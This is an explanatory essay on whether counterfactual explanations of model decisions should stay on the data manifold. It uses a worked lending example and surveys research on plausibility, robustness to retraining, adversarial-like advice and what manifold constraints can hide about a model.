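# Should counterfactual explanations be constrained to the data manifold?

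## What is a counterfactual explanation, and what does it mean to keep it on the data manifold?

A counterfactual explanation tells a person how their data would have had to differ for a model to make a different decision. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that their annual income was £30,000 and that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives this example. It proposed such explanations as part of a legal argument over whether European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The explanations were meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a better one. Part of the appeal is that nobody has to examine the model's inner workings, so the explanation can be one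 line about the applicant's income even if the model is a large neural network with more than ten million adjustable numbers.

Researchers also use the term, often shortened to "counterfactual", for the changed input itself, which is a version of the person's data for which the model gives the desired decision. There are usually many counterfactuals. The applicant on £30,000 would presumably get the loan at £90,000 as well, or at £45,000 if they were also ten years older and had a different job. Any method therefore needs a rule for choosing among counterfactuals, and researchers disagree over whether that rule should allow only inputs that resemble real people's data.

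### The search for the nearest approved case

Wachter and colleagues choose the smallest change that works. To train a model, one holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights until its predictions match the known answers. To find a counterfactual, they hold the weights fixed and adjust the input. The search minimises, over candidate inputs x′, the quantity

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's original input, f(x′) is the model's score for the candidate x′, y′ is the desired score, and d measures the distance between the candidate and the original. The first term penalizes missing the desired score, and the second penalizes distance from the original input. The number λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. In practice, the search solves for x′ with an initial λ, then raises λ and solves again until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

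The counterfactual depends heavily on the choice of d. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (the median distance of its values from their own median), then adding up the results. A change then counts for less in a feature that varies widely, and the counterfactuals tend to alter only a few features. Wachter and colleagues also tried plain squared distance on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. The search returned values such as 0.9 and −0.4 for race, which is coded as 0 or 1 in the data. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, one student's grade-point average came out at −1.6 and another's at 8.4. The weighted distance avoided these values and left the grade-point averages unchanged.

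That fix changes only the distance measure and the coding of one feature, so the objective still doesn't require x′ to resemble a real person. It treats the features as if each could change independently of the others. The authors defend this assumption because accurate causal models are hard to build, and because one use of a counterfactual is to help people spot a wrong entry in their own file, where an error in one field need not come with an error in another. They do see a problem with images, where the same search finds changes too small for a person to notice, apparently because the altered images lie just outside the space of real ones. They conclude that a counterfactual should come from a "possible world", and that this matters at least as much as closeness.

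Later work turned this remark into mathematics. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, give the constrained version as

minimise ℓ(h(x′), y′) + C · θ(x′, x), subject to x′ ∈ P

Here, ℓ is the loss for missing the desired decision, h is the model, and θ is the penalty on distance. The weight C now multiplies the distance penalty instead of the loss. The only substantive change from the earlier search is that the answer must belong to P, a set of plausible points.

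P can be a very mild restriction. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) includes among plausibility constraints the rule that each feature must take an admissible value, which would rule out a grade-point average of −1.6. The disputed constraints are stronger because they restrict combinations of values that may each be unremarkable alone.

### The data manifold

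The features of real cases depend on one another. Older people have had more time to accumulate work experience, and people who earn more tend to save more. So most of the possible combinations of values don't describe any real person. Photographs are a more extreme example, because colouring each pixel at random almost always produces static.

The data manifold is the region of input space where real cases lie. In geometry, a manifold is a shape, such as a curve or a surface, that looks flat from close up and may have fewer dimensions than the space around it. Machine learning researchers use the word loosely, for a region that is often much thinner than the whole space. An input is on-manifold if it lies inside this region and off-manifold otherwise. A manifold constraint requires the counterfactual to lie on or near the manifold.

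Nobody observes the data manifold directly. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) describes the process that generates the data as "true and unobserved". A lender, for example, has a finite list of past applicants and has to estimate from it where applicants in general can be found. In working software, a manifold constraint therefore keeps counterfactuals on an estimate of the manifold, including any errors in that estimate. If few people of some kind have applied, the estimate may well place the next such applicant off the manifold.

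### A lender with two numbers

For example, a lender might know each applicant's yearly income and yearly savings, both in thousands. In its data, savings are always one fifth of income, so past applicants sit at points such as (30, 6) and (60, 12). The possible inputs form a plane, and the data manifold is a line in that plane. A new applicant has an income of 40 and savings of 8. The lender uses income as the score, and approval requires a score of 50.

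With distance measured in plain thousands, the unconstrained search settles at an income of 50 − 1/(2λ), which is 45 when λ is 0.1, 49.5 when λ is 1 and 49.95 when λ is 10. Savings stay at 8, because changing them would add distance without improving the score. As λ grows, the answer approaches (50, 8).

With the manifold constraint, savings must be a fifth of income, so an income of 50 requires savings of 10, and the counterfactual is (50, 10).

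The lender would approve both. Without weighting, the constrained answer, (50, 10), is 12 thousand from the applicant, and (50, 8) is 10 thousand away. Under the weighted distance of Wachter and colleagues, (50, 10) is twice as far away as (50, 8), because savings vary only a fifth as much as income, so a change of 2 in savings counts for as much as a change of 10 in income. The extra savings make no difference to the decision under this rule. They appear in the answer because people with an income of 50 save 10. However, other rules that agree with this one on every real applicant could treat (50, 8) quite differently.

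The answer also depends on how the lender imposes the constraint. The simplest way is to choose among training cases, as Kuhl and colleagues do. If the nearest past applicant with an approval had an income of 52, the counterfactual is (52, 10.4). Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, consider the restriction to training cases a major drawback where data are sparse, and set a density threshold instead. They use the training data to estimate how densely cases of the desired class lie around a point, and admit only points where the estimate is at or above the threshold. The estimated density spreads around the line, so the permitted region is a band. If the band extends by 1 in savings to either side, the answer is (50, 9). *ACE* (2025) similarly uses an outlier score, with an infinite penalty for any candidate past the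 cut-off. Other methods search in the latent space of a surrogate generator, a second model trained on the data. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, use an autoencoder, which learns to compress each case into a few numbers (its latent representation) and to expand those numbers back into a full case. Their search makes small changes to the compressed numbers, expands the result, and stops when the classifier's decision changes. For this lender, one compressed number z would be enough, and it would expand to an income of 5z and savings of z. Moving z from 8 to 10 yields (50, 10), and no value of z yields (50, 8).

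Most of these methods return one or a few points. In *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026) instead take a learned distribution of favourable cases, reweight it towards cases that require few, small changes from the applicant, and sample from it. They discard any sample that the classifier would still reject.

### Valid, plausible, faithful, realizable

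Four properties of a counterfactual are easy to run together, partly because the literature does not keep its vocabulary straight.

A counterfactual is valid if the model returns the desired decision for it. Under the income rule, the point (50, 8) is valid but (48, 9.6) is not, even though it lies on the line.

A counterfactual is plausible if it resembles real cases of the desired class, which Altmeyer and colleagues define as being distributed like the true cases of that class. The point (50, 10) is plausible, but (45, 9) is not, even though it is on the manifold, because the real applicants it resembles were all rejected. Artelt and Hammer prove that if a classifier never errs, the nearest point of sufficient density in the desired class is automatically valid. Real classifiers do err, so a point can be plausible without being valid, or the reverse.

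A faithful counterfactual is consistent with what the model has learned about the data, which is a stricter requirement than validity. Altmeyer and colleagues illustrate the difference by using three methods to turn an image of a handwritten nine into a "seven". The classifier gave all three results a very high probability of being a seven, so all three are valid. But one was almost indistinguishable from the original nine, one looked like an adversarial example (an input altered to fool the classifier), and one looked much more like a seven. Because validity doesn't distinguish which result best reflects what the classifier has learned about sevens, they use the model's own scores to build a separate measure of faithfulness. In the lending case, a rule that scores only income has learned nothing about how savings vary with income, so (50, 8) is as consistent with the rule as (50, 10) and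 can be faithful without being plausible.

The word "faithful" can mislead here, because Pawelczyk and colleagues use it to mean plausible. They call a counterfactual faithful when it is not an outlier and lies close to correctly classified cases.

Finally, a state is realizable if the person could reach it. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a Middle Eastern doctoral student whom the United States refuses a visa for a conference. Students from other countries with the same field and academic record may well have got one, so a counterfactual with a different birthplace is plausible, but the student cannot act on it. A state can also be realizable without being plausible. Suppose the applicant with an income of 40 gets a rise to 50 and spends the whole increase on a larger flat. That puts them at (50, 8), where the lender has never seen anyone.

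Some definitions merge the two ideas. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, require a plausible counterfactual to come from the data manifold and "thus be achievable in real life", though they also list actionability as a separate property. For the visa applicant, being on the manifold does not make the counterfactual achievable. Sabu and colleagues define feasibility without reference to plausibility. They require that fixed attributes stay fixed, that others change only in permitted directions, and that known causal relations hold. *GradCFA* (2026) also separates the two. It scores realism by the distance to the nearest observed cases, and lets users name features that must not change, because some changes are impossible even when the resulting case looks ordinary.

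Even when a counterfactual state is realizable, a person still needs to know how to reach it. Recourse is the action a person can take to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. Karimi and colleagues stress that a counterfactual explanation describes the profile that would have succeeded, but not the actions that would produce it. For example, the applicant can't learn from the profile (50, 10) whether to ask for a rise or look for another job.

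Supporters of a manifold constraint argue that a counterfactual should describe only cases that resemble real data, because advice based on other cases may be impossible to follow or may exploit quirks of the model. Opponents reply that the constraint describes the data rather than the model, and can hide how the model treats unusual inputs.

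## Why might an off-manifold counterfactual be bad advice?

Supporters of a manifold constraint make four complaints about off-manifold counterfactuals. The person may be unable to reach the state described. The change may flip the decision only because of a quirk in the model. No real case may support the model's answer for that state. And the answer may change when the lender retrains or replaces the model. Papers often conflate these complaints, but one can apply to a counterfactual without the others, and a manifold constraint addresses some much better than others.

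### States nobody can reach, and states few people are in

Some off-manifold advice is impossible to follow. Suppose a model rejected the applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 8, but would approve the same income with savings of 45. Nobody can save £45,000 a year from an income of £40,000. An applicant who got a raise but saved no more could reach (50, 8), which is rare but possible. Yet a density estimate gives both (40, 45) and (50, 8) a low value, and both fall outside a band that extends by 1 in savings on each side of the line. Widening the band to 2 would include (50, 8), but the band's width reflects how much past applicants varied, not what an applicant can do.

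*On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) reports the advice that three methods gave to one rejected applicant in Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset of borrowers. The applicant had no real-estate loans, three payments that were 30 to 59 days late and four that were more than 90 days late. A method that looks for the closest approved point proposed, among other things, −0.13 real-estate loans. Another method proposed one fewer payment that was 30 to 59 days late and two more that were 60 to 89 days late. The paper's own method, which searches with an autoencoder, proposed no late payments and a slightly higher income.

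Having −0.13 loans is impossible, but −0.13 is so close to 0, an ordinary value, that a smooth density estimate might well accept it. A rule that the number of loans must be a non-negative integer would exclude it without estimating density. Making two more late payments is possible, but absurd as advice. The plausible answer cannot be acted on directly either, because nobody can undo seven late payments. The applicant would have to wait until the record no longer counts them.

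Recent work still treats rare profiles as if they were impossible to reach. *P2CE* (Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2026) distinguishes feasible changes, which the individual can achieve, from plausible profiles, which are probable given the data, but then discards outliers on the ground that such a point "is not reachable". Its example of a profile to avoid is a young person with high investments. This is uncommon, as the paper says, but some young people do inherit money, and a density estimate doesn't show whether a particular person is about to.

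If the worry is that advice may be too hard to follow, one can measure difficulty directly. For tabular data, Pawelczyk and colleagues add up how many percentiles each feature has to move. Their example is an invented 22-year-old without a degree. One suggestion cuts her credit card debt from 5,000 to 3,500 and raises her savings from 200 to 600, a total of 40 percentile points. The other raises her monthly income from 2,500 to 10,000 and cuts her other loans from five to two, a total of 75 points, and also makes her an outlier. The implausible advice is harder to follow in this example, but in their experiments on real data, the counterfactuals that stayed close to real cases were the harder ones.

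A filter that rejects rare cases along with impossible ones may also leave people with no advice. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (Ali, 2026) compared a recourse search with and without a filter made of three outlier detectors, each set to reject about 5% of real cases. Both versions held fixed the features a person cannot change and let others move only in permitted directions. On Give Me Some Credit, the search found recourse for 92.4% of rejected applicants without the filter and 31.8% with it. Among applicants who got an answer both ways, the filter raised the total change required by an average of 0.30 standard deviations. On Adult, a census dataset, the share with recourse fell only from 59.7% to 54.2%.

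Much of the loss of recourse on the credit data came from one detector. An isolation forest, which flags cases that a few splits of the data can separate from the rest, cut the share with recourse to 33.8% by itself. Local outlier factor, which compares the density around a case with that around its neighbours, cut it only to 89.2%. These figures come from a single-author preprint and need some care, partly because the isolation forest still flags 30% of the counterfactuals that survived the full filter. Ali attributes this to a different reference threshold. Even so, a gap of 55 percentage points between two standard detectors suggests that whether advice counts as off-manifold can depend heavily on the choice of detector.

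### Advice that works like an adversarial example

Artelt and Hammer call counterfactuals in their simplest form "very similar to adversarial examples", which are inputs altered to fool a classifier. Freiesleben (2021) points out in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that the same optimisation problem yields both counterfactuals and adversarial examples.

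The lender's data show how this could affect an applicant. Suppose the lender's model computes the score as

20 × savings − 3 × income

and still approves at 50. For everyone on the line, savings are a fifth of income, so 20 × savings equals 4 × income and the score comes out as income. No past applicant could reveal any difference between this rule and the income rule. Off the line, the two rules disagree wildly. The applicant at (40, 8) now needs to save only another £500 a year, because (40, 8.5) scores 170 − 120 = 50. A rise without extra savings does harm, because (50, 8) scores 160 − 150 = 10. The data never showed the model how to respond to savings when income stays the same, so its response is arbitrary, and a search for the smallest change goes straight to it.

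Freiesleben attributes to Szegedy and colleagues an early explanation of adversarial examples: they lie mainly in regions of low probability, where neither training nor test data would reveal the model's error. If so, staying close to the data should remove many of them. Requiring savings to be exactly a fifth of income excludes (40, 8.5), but the band that extends by 1 to either side allows it, unless the density estimate counts only approved applicants, who all have incomes of 50 or more.

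An off-manifold counterfactual is not necessarily an adversarial example, however. According to Freiesleben, an adversarial example must be misclassified, meaning that the model's answer is wrong by some independent standard. A counterfactual only needs a different answer, which may be correct, but it should be as close as possible to the original input, a requirement that is looser for adversarial examples. Under the income rule, (50, 8) would be a misclassification if people who earn 50 and save 8 tend to default. The lender has no data on such people, which is a reason to distrust the approval but doesn't show that it is a mistake.

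Models can also have exploitable quirks in regions where data is plentiful. Freiesleben imagines a bank whose model has learned that applicants with more pets repay more often, perhaps because pets are expensive and wealthier people tend to own more of them. An applicant declares two more pets than they own and gets the loan, though their finances haven't changed. The false application resembles many real ones, so a manifold constraint would probably accept the counterfactual, and the bank would instead need a model that doesn't use pets.

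Pawelczyk and colleagues argue that counterfactuals do not fool a classifier in the classical sense, because people have to make a real effort to get the new decision. This argument is good when the advice is to earn £10,000 more, but much weaker when the advice is to save £500 or get two goldfish, which takes little effort.

### Decisions that no real case supports

A classifier gives an answer for every input, including inputs in regions where it has seen no data. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) warns about pockets of input space where the model gives the desired decision but which are not connected to any real case that received it. The paper gives the example of a physician whose diagnostic tool explains its prediction with a case unlike any in existing medical records, and calls such an explanation useless, if not dangerous.

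They define a counterfactual as justified if a continuous path leads from it to a training case that the model correctly places in the same class, and the path never crosses the decision boundary. A counterfactual without such a path is unjustified. Because a black-box model gives no map of its boundary, they check for paths by sampling:

1. Find the nearest correctly classified training case of the other class, and scatter random points in the ball that is centred on the original input and reaches out to that case.
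2. Keep the points that the model puts in the other class, and link any two that lie within a small distance ε of each other.
3. Count a point as justified if a chain of links connects it to the training case.
4. For clusters that remain unconnected, widen the search shell by shell to take in further training cases. A cluster that never connects is unjustified.

The experiments used four datasets and mostly random forests of 200 trees. Between 29% and 81% of test cases had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby, with the highest share in data on criminal recidivism. On Boston housing data, the share was 63% for a random forest and 29% for a support vector classifier, so it depends on the model as well as the data.

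These percentages count a case even if the pocket near it is tiny. On average, 26.6% of nearby counterfactuals were unjustified for recidivism, 16.0% for the housing forest and 0.05% for a small dataset of iris flowers. Laugel and colleagues then ran three existing counterfactual methods on only the cases where at least 25% of nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Depending on the method and dataset, 63% to 100% of the resulting counterfactuals were justified, and on recidivism the range was 94% to 98%. The 63% comes from the iris data, where the average unjustified share was so low that very few flowers can have qualified for the test. The experiments show that unjustified counterfactuals exist and that ordinary methods sometimes return them, but not that this happens often.

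The cause of these pockets is less clear. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) mentions overfitting and excessive generalisation as possible sources of misleading counterfactuals. But Laugel and colleagues observe that a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training case has no unjustified counterfactuals, even though such classifiers overfit easily.

Connectedness is also a much weaker requirement than a manifold constraint. Counterfactuals for logistic regression are always justified, because the boundary is flat and a straight line joins any approved point to any real approved case without crossing it. Both of the lender's rules have flat boundaries too, so (50, 8) is justified under the income rule although it is off-manifold, and (40, 8.5) is justified under the rule that heavily rewards savings although its approval is an accident of training. A justified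 counterfactual can therefore still exploit a quirk of the model. Consistent with this, Laugel and colleagues say at the end of the paper that their ongoing experiments suggest adversarial examples meet the definition of justification.

### When the lender changes the model

The lender may have a different model by the time applicants have acted on its advice. If the lender switches from the income rule to the rule that rewards savings, an applicant who was told to aim for (50, 8) will score 10 and fail, while (50, 10) still scores 50 and passes. If the lender instead keeps the income rule but raises the threshold to 51, both points fail. A manifold constraint guards against a switch between models that differ only on unusual applicants, but not against a shift in the boundary among ordinary applicants. Guarding against that shift requires a counterfactual with a margin, such as (55, 11).

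Several models can be about equally accurate overall and still give different predictions for the same person, which Pawelczyk and colleagues studied under the name predictive multiplicity. They used two datasets, Give Me Some Credit and HELOC, which covers home equity credit lines. For each rejected applicant, they generated counterfactuals for one model and checked whether other models of similar accuracy would also approve them. These included other versions of the same type of model and models of a different type, such as a random forest in place of a linear model. They compared two methods that sought small changes with a third that searched with an autoencoder. Other models approved the autoencoder's counterfactuals more often in every comparison except the one from random forests to linear models on HELOC. The autoencoder's counterfactuals also required larger changes on both datasets.

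According to the same paper, given a perfect generator, the data-supported counterfactual should cost less than twice as much as the closest one. This bound can't hold for every model if the counterfactual must also be valid. Under the rule that rewards savings, for example, the closest counterfactual is £500 away, but the nearest valid point on the line, (50, 10), is £12,000 away.

*Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues, 2021) measures how far a counterfactual moves when random noise is added to the person's data and the model stays the same. The paper shows that for a linear classifier with d features, noise of variance 1 in each feature moves the closest counterfactual by an expected squared distance of d − 1. This is because the closest counterfactual is the original input projected onto the decision boundary, and projection removes the noise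 in only one direction. A density constraint reduced the movement for all three models on all three datasets, but by very different amounts. With softmax regression, the median distance fell from 10.16 to 1.87 on a wine dataset but only from 24.04 to 22.48 on a breast cancer dataset. These results support the view that plausible counterfactuals give similar people more similar advice, but the experiment did not test retraining.

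Later tests of retraining qualify the 2020 result. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* (2022) agrees that counterfactuals on the manifold survive retraining more often than the closest ones, but finds that being on the manifold may not be enough. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) therefore treats plausibility and robustness to retraining as separate requirements. The counterfactual must be plausible, and a set proportion of retrained models must also give it the desired outcome.

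The broadest comparison is by Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets and made 200 altered versions of each network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change. The changes included new random starting weights, flipped labels, a different architecture, small random shifts in the weights, and training data that was resampled, added or deleted. They generated each counterfactual once, for the original network, and then measured its survival rate, the share of altered networks that still gave the desired decision. The table shows the average survival rate for four of the counterfactual methods, with the average distance from the original case in brackets.

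| Method | Breast cancer | Diabetes | Wine quality | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search of Wachter and colleagues | 67.8% (1.16) | 58.6% (0.45) | 60.2% (0.31) | 52.1% (0.44) |
| Nearest neighbour | 94.8% (1.55) | 85.9% (1.20) | 82.0% (0.72) | 83.1% (0.86) |
| APΔS | 58.5% (0.69) | 83.5% (0.28) | 95.7% (0.24) | 94.7% (0.36) |
| RobX, balanced setting | 99.9% (1.92) | 100.0% (1.36) | 99.9% (0.80) | 100.0% (0.96) |

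Between a third and a half of the counterfactuals from the unconstrained search no longer got the desired decision after the networks changed, even though each of the eight kinds of change altered at most 5% of the networks' ordinary predictions on average. Choosing the nearest past case with the desired decision did much better on every dataset, which agrees with the 2020 finding.

But resemblance to real cases doesn't seem to matter most. APΔS tries many small random changes to the network's weights and looks for a counterfactual that survives nearly all of them. It doesn't try to stay near the data, yet on wine quality and HELOC it beat the nearest neighbour with less than half the change. It did badly on breast cancer, where only 11% of its counterfactuals survived a new set of starting weights. RobX checks that the model keeps giving the desired decision for random points around the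 candidate. If a candidate fails, RobX moves it towards a nearby training case that passes. Almost all of its counterfactuals survived, but they required larger changes. Kostrzewa and Zięba did not measure plausibility, so their results can't separate the effect of being near real cases from that of being well inside the approved region. The results do show that a lender who wants durable advice can test for durability directly.

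### The counterfactual is still true of the model

The main reply is that a valid counterfactual is true of the model, however odd it looks. Under the income rule, the lender approves (50, 8). If the applicant gets there and the same model scores them again, they get the loan, even if nobody like them has applied before. The reply holds even for the accidental approval at (40, 8.5). An applicant who can choose between saving another £500 and earning another £10,000 has good reason to want to know about the £500. The approval may be due to a flaw in the lender's model, but the applicant gains from it.

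This answers the complaints about quirks and missing support, at least from the applicant's side, but it doesn't help with states that nobody can reach. It also depends on the same model scoring the applicant again under the same conditions. Pawelczyk and colleagues, following a list by Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, count a stable model among four hidden assumptions behind counterfactual explanations. Kostrzewa and Zięba note that a lender may retrain, add new data or change its training procedure before an applicant can act. Advice that exploits a flaw in the model is especially likely to stop working, because a lender that approves many people for saving another £500 and then sees them default has a strong reason to fix the model. The assumption also fails if the lender sends unusual applications to a human underwriter, or if the applicant reaches an income of 49.8 when the advice was 50.

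A lender could remove most of this risk by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period. Without such a promise, an applicant who follows off-manifold advice may be rejected by a later model, and usually can't tell how likely that is. As of 2020, Pawelczyk and colleagues knew of no legal framework for people whose advice becomes harder to carry out after a model update.

A plausible end state doesn't come with a path to it. Artelt and Hammer describe a method that finds one by linking training cases that lie close together and taking the shortest route through them to a case with the desired decision, so that every intermediate goal is a real case. The applicant may still be unable to follow this route, because it is made up of other people's circumstances. Reaching a plausible end state also doesn't guarantee that the applicant has become a better borrower. For example, an applicant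 whose income has risen to 50 might borrow £2,000 from a relative to show savings of 10. They would match the lender's typical approved customer exactly but be less able to repay than the form suggests.

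## What can a manifold constraint hide about the model?

A constrained search chooses only among inputs on the manifold, so the model's scores for other inputs don't affect the result. If two models differ only off the manifold, an applicant gets the same counterfactual from both. Opponents of the constraint see this as its main defect.

### Why the search cannot tell such models apart

The proof takes a few lines. Let f and g be two models that give the same score to every input in P, the set of plausible points. For an applicant x and an approval score t, the constrained search under f finds the x′ that

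minimises d(x, x′), subject to x′ ∈ P and f(x′) ≥ t

Every candidate lies in P, where f and g agree, so a candidate passes under f exactly when it passes under g. The distance d doesn't depend on the model. Both searches therefore minimise the same quantity over the same set and have the same solution. Pawelczyk and colleagues define data-supported counterfactuals by such a search, in which P contains every point with positive probability under the true data distribution.

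In practice, two searches could still return different answers if the optimiser stops early or breaks ties between equally close points differently. Real models also rarely agree exactly, but if their scores on P differ by at most ε, any counterfactual that clears the threshold by ε under one model is valid under the other.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*. If the data have n features but occupy a region of only d dimensions, the features satisfy n − d equations. If these equations make a quantity zero, adding it to any of the model's inputs doesn't change the output on the data. So each model belongs to a large class of models that behave identically on real cases. Frye and colleagues work on feature attribution, which divides a prediction into contributions from individual features. They argue for staying on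 the manifold because, in their view, models that behave alike on the data should get the same explanation.

### Three rules that no past applicant can distinguish

The lender's data satisfy one equation, 5 × savings − income = 0. Adding any multiple of the left-hand side to a score leaves every past applicant's score unchanged. Starting from income and adding it zero, one or four times produces three rules:

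- Rule A: income
- Rule B: 5 × savings
- Rule C: 20 × savings − 3 × income

Rule A is the income rule from the earlier examples, and rule C is the one that heavily rewards savings. All three rules approve at a score of 50. The table shows the applicant's scores now and after each of four possible changes.

| Income and savings (thousands) | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (40, 8), the applicant | 40 | 40 | 40 |
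| (50, 10), the constrained answer | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| (50, 8) | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| (40, 10) | 40 | 50 | 80 |
| (40, 8.5) | 40 | 42.5 | 50 |

The constrained answer is (50, 10) under every rule. If the search may leave the line and change one feature, the smallest change that works is £10,000 more income under A, £2,000 more savings under B, and £500 more savings under C.

An applicant who concludes from (50, 10) that both income and savings matter will be wrong about savings under rule A and about income under rule B. The mistake is most harmful under rule C, where a raise to 50 with no extra savings cuts the score from 40 to 10. The constrained answer doesn't show this. Even an applicant who gets the raise and increases savings to 9.5, most of the way to the target, scores 190 − 150 = 40, the same as before the changes.

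A looser constraint hides less about the model. If the constraint allows any point within 1 of the line in savings, the closest approved point in this band is (50, 9) under A, (45, 10) under B and (40, 8.5) under C. The answers differ because the band includes points off the line, where the rules disagree.

### Safe across models and uninformative about any one of them

An applicant who reaches (50, 10) gets the loan under all three rules, so the advice still works if the lender switches among them. For the same reason, someone who sees only (50, 10) can't work out which rule the lender uses. Advice that is the same for every model in a class gives no information about which one is in use. The robustness to retraining that supporters value therefore comes partly from leaving out what distinguishes one model from another.

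The constrained answer does show where the decision boundary crosses the line. The applicant learns that people with ordinary savings need an income of 50, which rules out a lender that requires 60. But a long enough list of the lender's past decisions would show the same thing. The constrained answer doesn't show how the lender would treat someone whose savings are unusual for their income.

It also mixes facts about the model with facts about the population, such as the extra savings under rule A. Pawelczyk and colleagues remark that people may struggle to separate the causes of a classifier's behavior from causes in the world. They say this about methods that search for small changes, whose answers can look nonsensical, but (50, 10) can cause the same confusion even though it looks sensible.

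### Who is affected by off-manifold behaviour

Some real applicants are already off the manifold. The person who spent a raise on a larger flat is at (50, 8), where rule A approves and rules B and C reject. Rule C would have approved this person with the same savings and an income of £36,600, which is £13,400 less than they earn. A strict manifold constraint excludes this counterfactual, which would be bad advice but gives the applicant a very good reason to complain.

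*Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (Russell, 2019) describes a similar ground for contesting a decision. FICO, the credit scoring company that released the HELOC data, required that a more recent missed payment should never improve an applicant's prospects. A counterfactual showing that an applicant would have succeeded had they missed a payment 7 months ago rather than 15 would be direct evidence that the model broke this requirement. The example is hypothetical, since Russell's own model broke none of FICO's requirements of this kind. Such a counterfactual could also be on the manifold. Under rule C, however, the equivalent fault is visible only off the line, because along the line the score rises with income as it should.

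Off-manifold behaviour also matters when the population changes. Suppose rents rise and new applicants save a tenth of their income instead of a fifth. Rule A still scores them by income. Rule B now scores them at half their income, so it approves nobody who earns less than 100. Rule C's score is now 2 × income − 3 × income = −income, so it rejects everyone and ranks the highest earners last. Before rents rose, constrained counterfactuals would have been identical under all three rules. The lender could expose the differences by re-estimating the manifold with data on the new applicants, but by then it would have been turning people away for some time.

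When people use counterfactuals to check their own files for errors, as Wachter and colleagues suggest, the constraint can hurt or help. Suppose a lender using rule B has recorded savings of 8 for someone with an income of 40 and savings of 10. The closest counterfactual is (40, 10), their true record, and they would probably spot the mistake. The constrained answer, (50, 10), includes an income they have never had. But if a clerk enters an applicant at (60, 12) as (60, 1.2), the recorded input is itself far from the line, and the closest approved point on the line is the correct record, (60, 12). Russell gives an example from the FICO data in which the only change needed was to replace a missing external risk estimate with 72. This showed the applicant exactly what was wrong with the file, and the completed file may have looked ordinary.

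The evidence on debugging is mixed too. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (Cito, Murali and colleagues, 2021) examines models at Facebook that flag problems in code changes, such as a change likely to slow a program down. The method blanks out parts of the code and fills the gaps with a language model, so that the altered code still looks natural. In a study with three users and 30 predictions, the users correctly judged 26 of the predictions as right or wrong. They said the strongest sign of a wrong prediction was an unreasonable counterfactual, such as one that pointed to irrelevant code.

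This seems to favour unreasonable counterfactuals, but the reasoning behind it depends on the constraint. If the model is accurate on natural code, and the altered code is natural, then a change in the prediction should mean that the true answer has changed. An engineer who can see that it hasn't has reason to think the model is wrong. This inference fails for unnatural code, because the model may simply be unreliable on it. Cito and colleagues regard a changed prediction on unnatural code as a robustness problem rather than an explanation. That distinction is reasonable for a programmer deciding whether to trust one warning, but an engineer responsible for the model would want to know about the robustness problem as well. The study was small and had no group that saw unconstrained counterfactuals, so it can't show how much the constraint helped.

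### What the law-school counterfactuals exposed

The law-school experiment of Wachter and colleagues is only partly a case in which an impossible counterfactual exposed racial bias. After they scaled the features, the search changed the race of the two black students from 1 to 0.4 and 0.2, and they write that this reveals a dependence between the decision and race. But the same search gave the three white students values of 0.2, 0.4 and −0.4, so these impossible values don't show the bias clearly.

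The pattern is much clearer in the corrected version, which allowed only 0 or 1 and used the weighted distance. One black student with a grade-point average of 3.3 and an entrance exam score of 28 would have needed to score 33.5 and be white to get an average predicted grade. None of the white students' counterfactuals changed their race. The black student couldn't become white, but a white student with those grades and that higher score is presumably ordinary, so the counterfactual could still lie on the manifold. A manifold constraint therefore might not have hidden the bias, though a rule that held race fixed would have.

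A preference for common profiles could still hide the bias in other cases. Russell points out that only 6% of the people in the dataset were black, so the weighted distance heavily penalised any change of race. The bias was therefore visible only in the counterfactuals for black students, and Russell thinks a slightly weaker bias might have gone unnoticed. Russell's own search, run on a different model of the same data, returns several counterfactuals for each person. One showed that changing only the race of a white student with an exam score of 48 would move the prediction from above average to below average. If the data contain few black students with scores that high, a density threshold could exclude this counterfactual.

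According to Wachter and colleagues, a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. They expect large-scale statistical analysis to be better at finding systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions. So removing the manifold constraint would not make counterfactuals an adequate audit.

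### Do absurd inputs tell us anything about the model?

Oliveira and colleagues argue that absurd scenarios "would not contain relevant information about the model". They say this to defend searching for the closest possible world, but their method also discards outliers. These two aims can conflict, as they do at (40, 8.5) under rule C.

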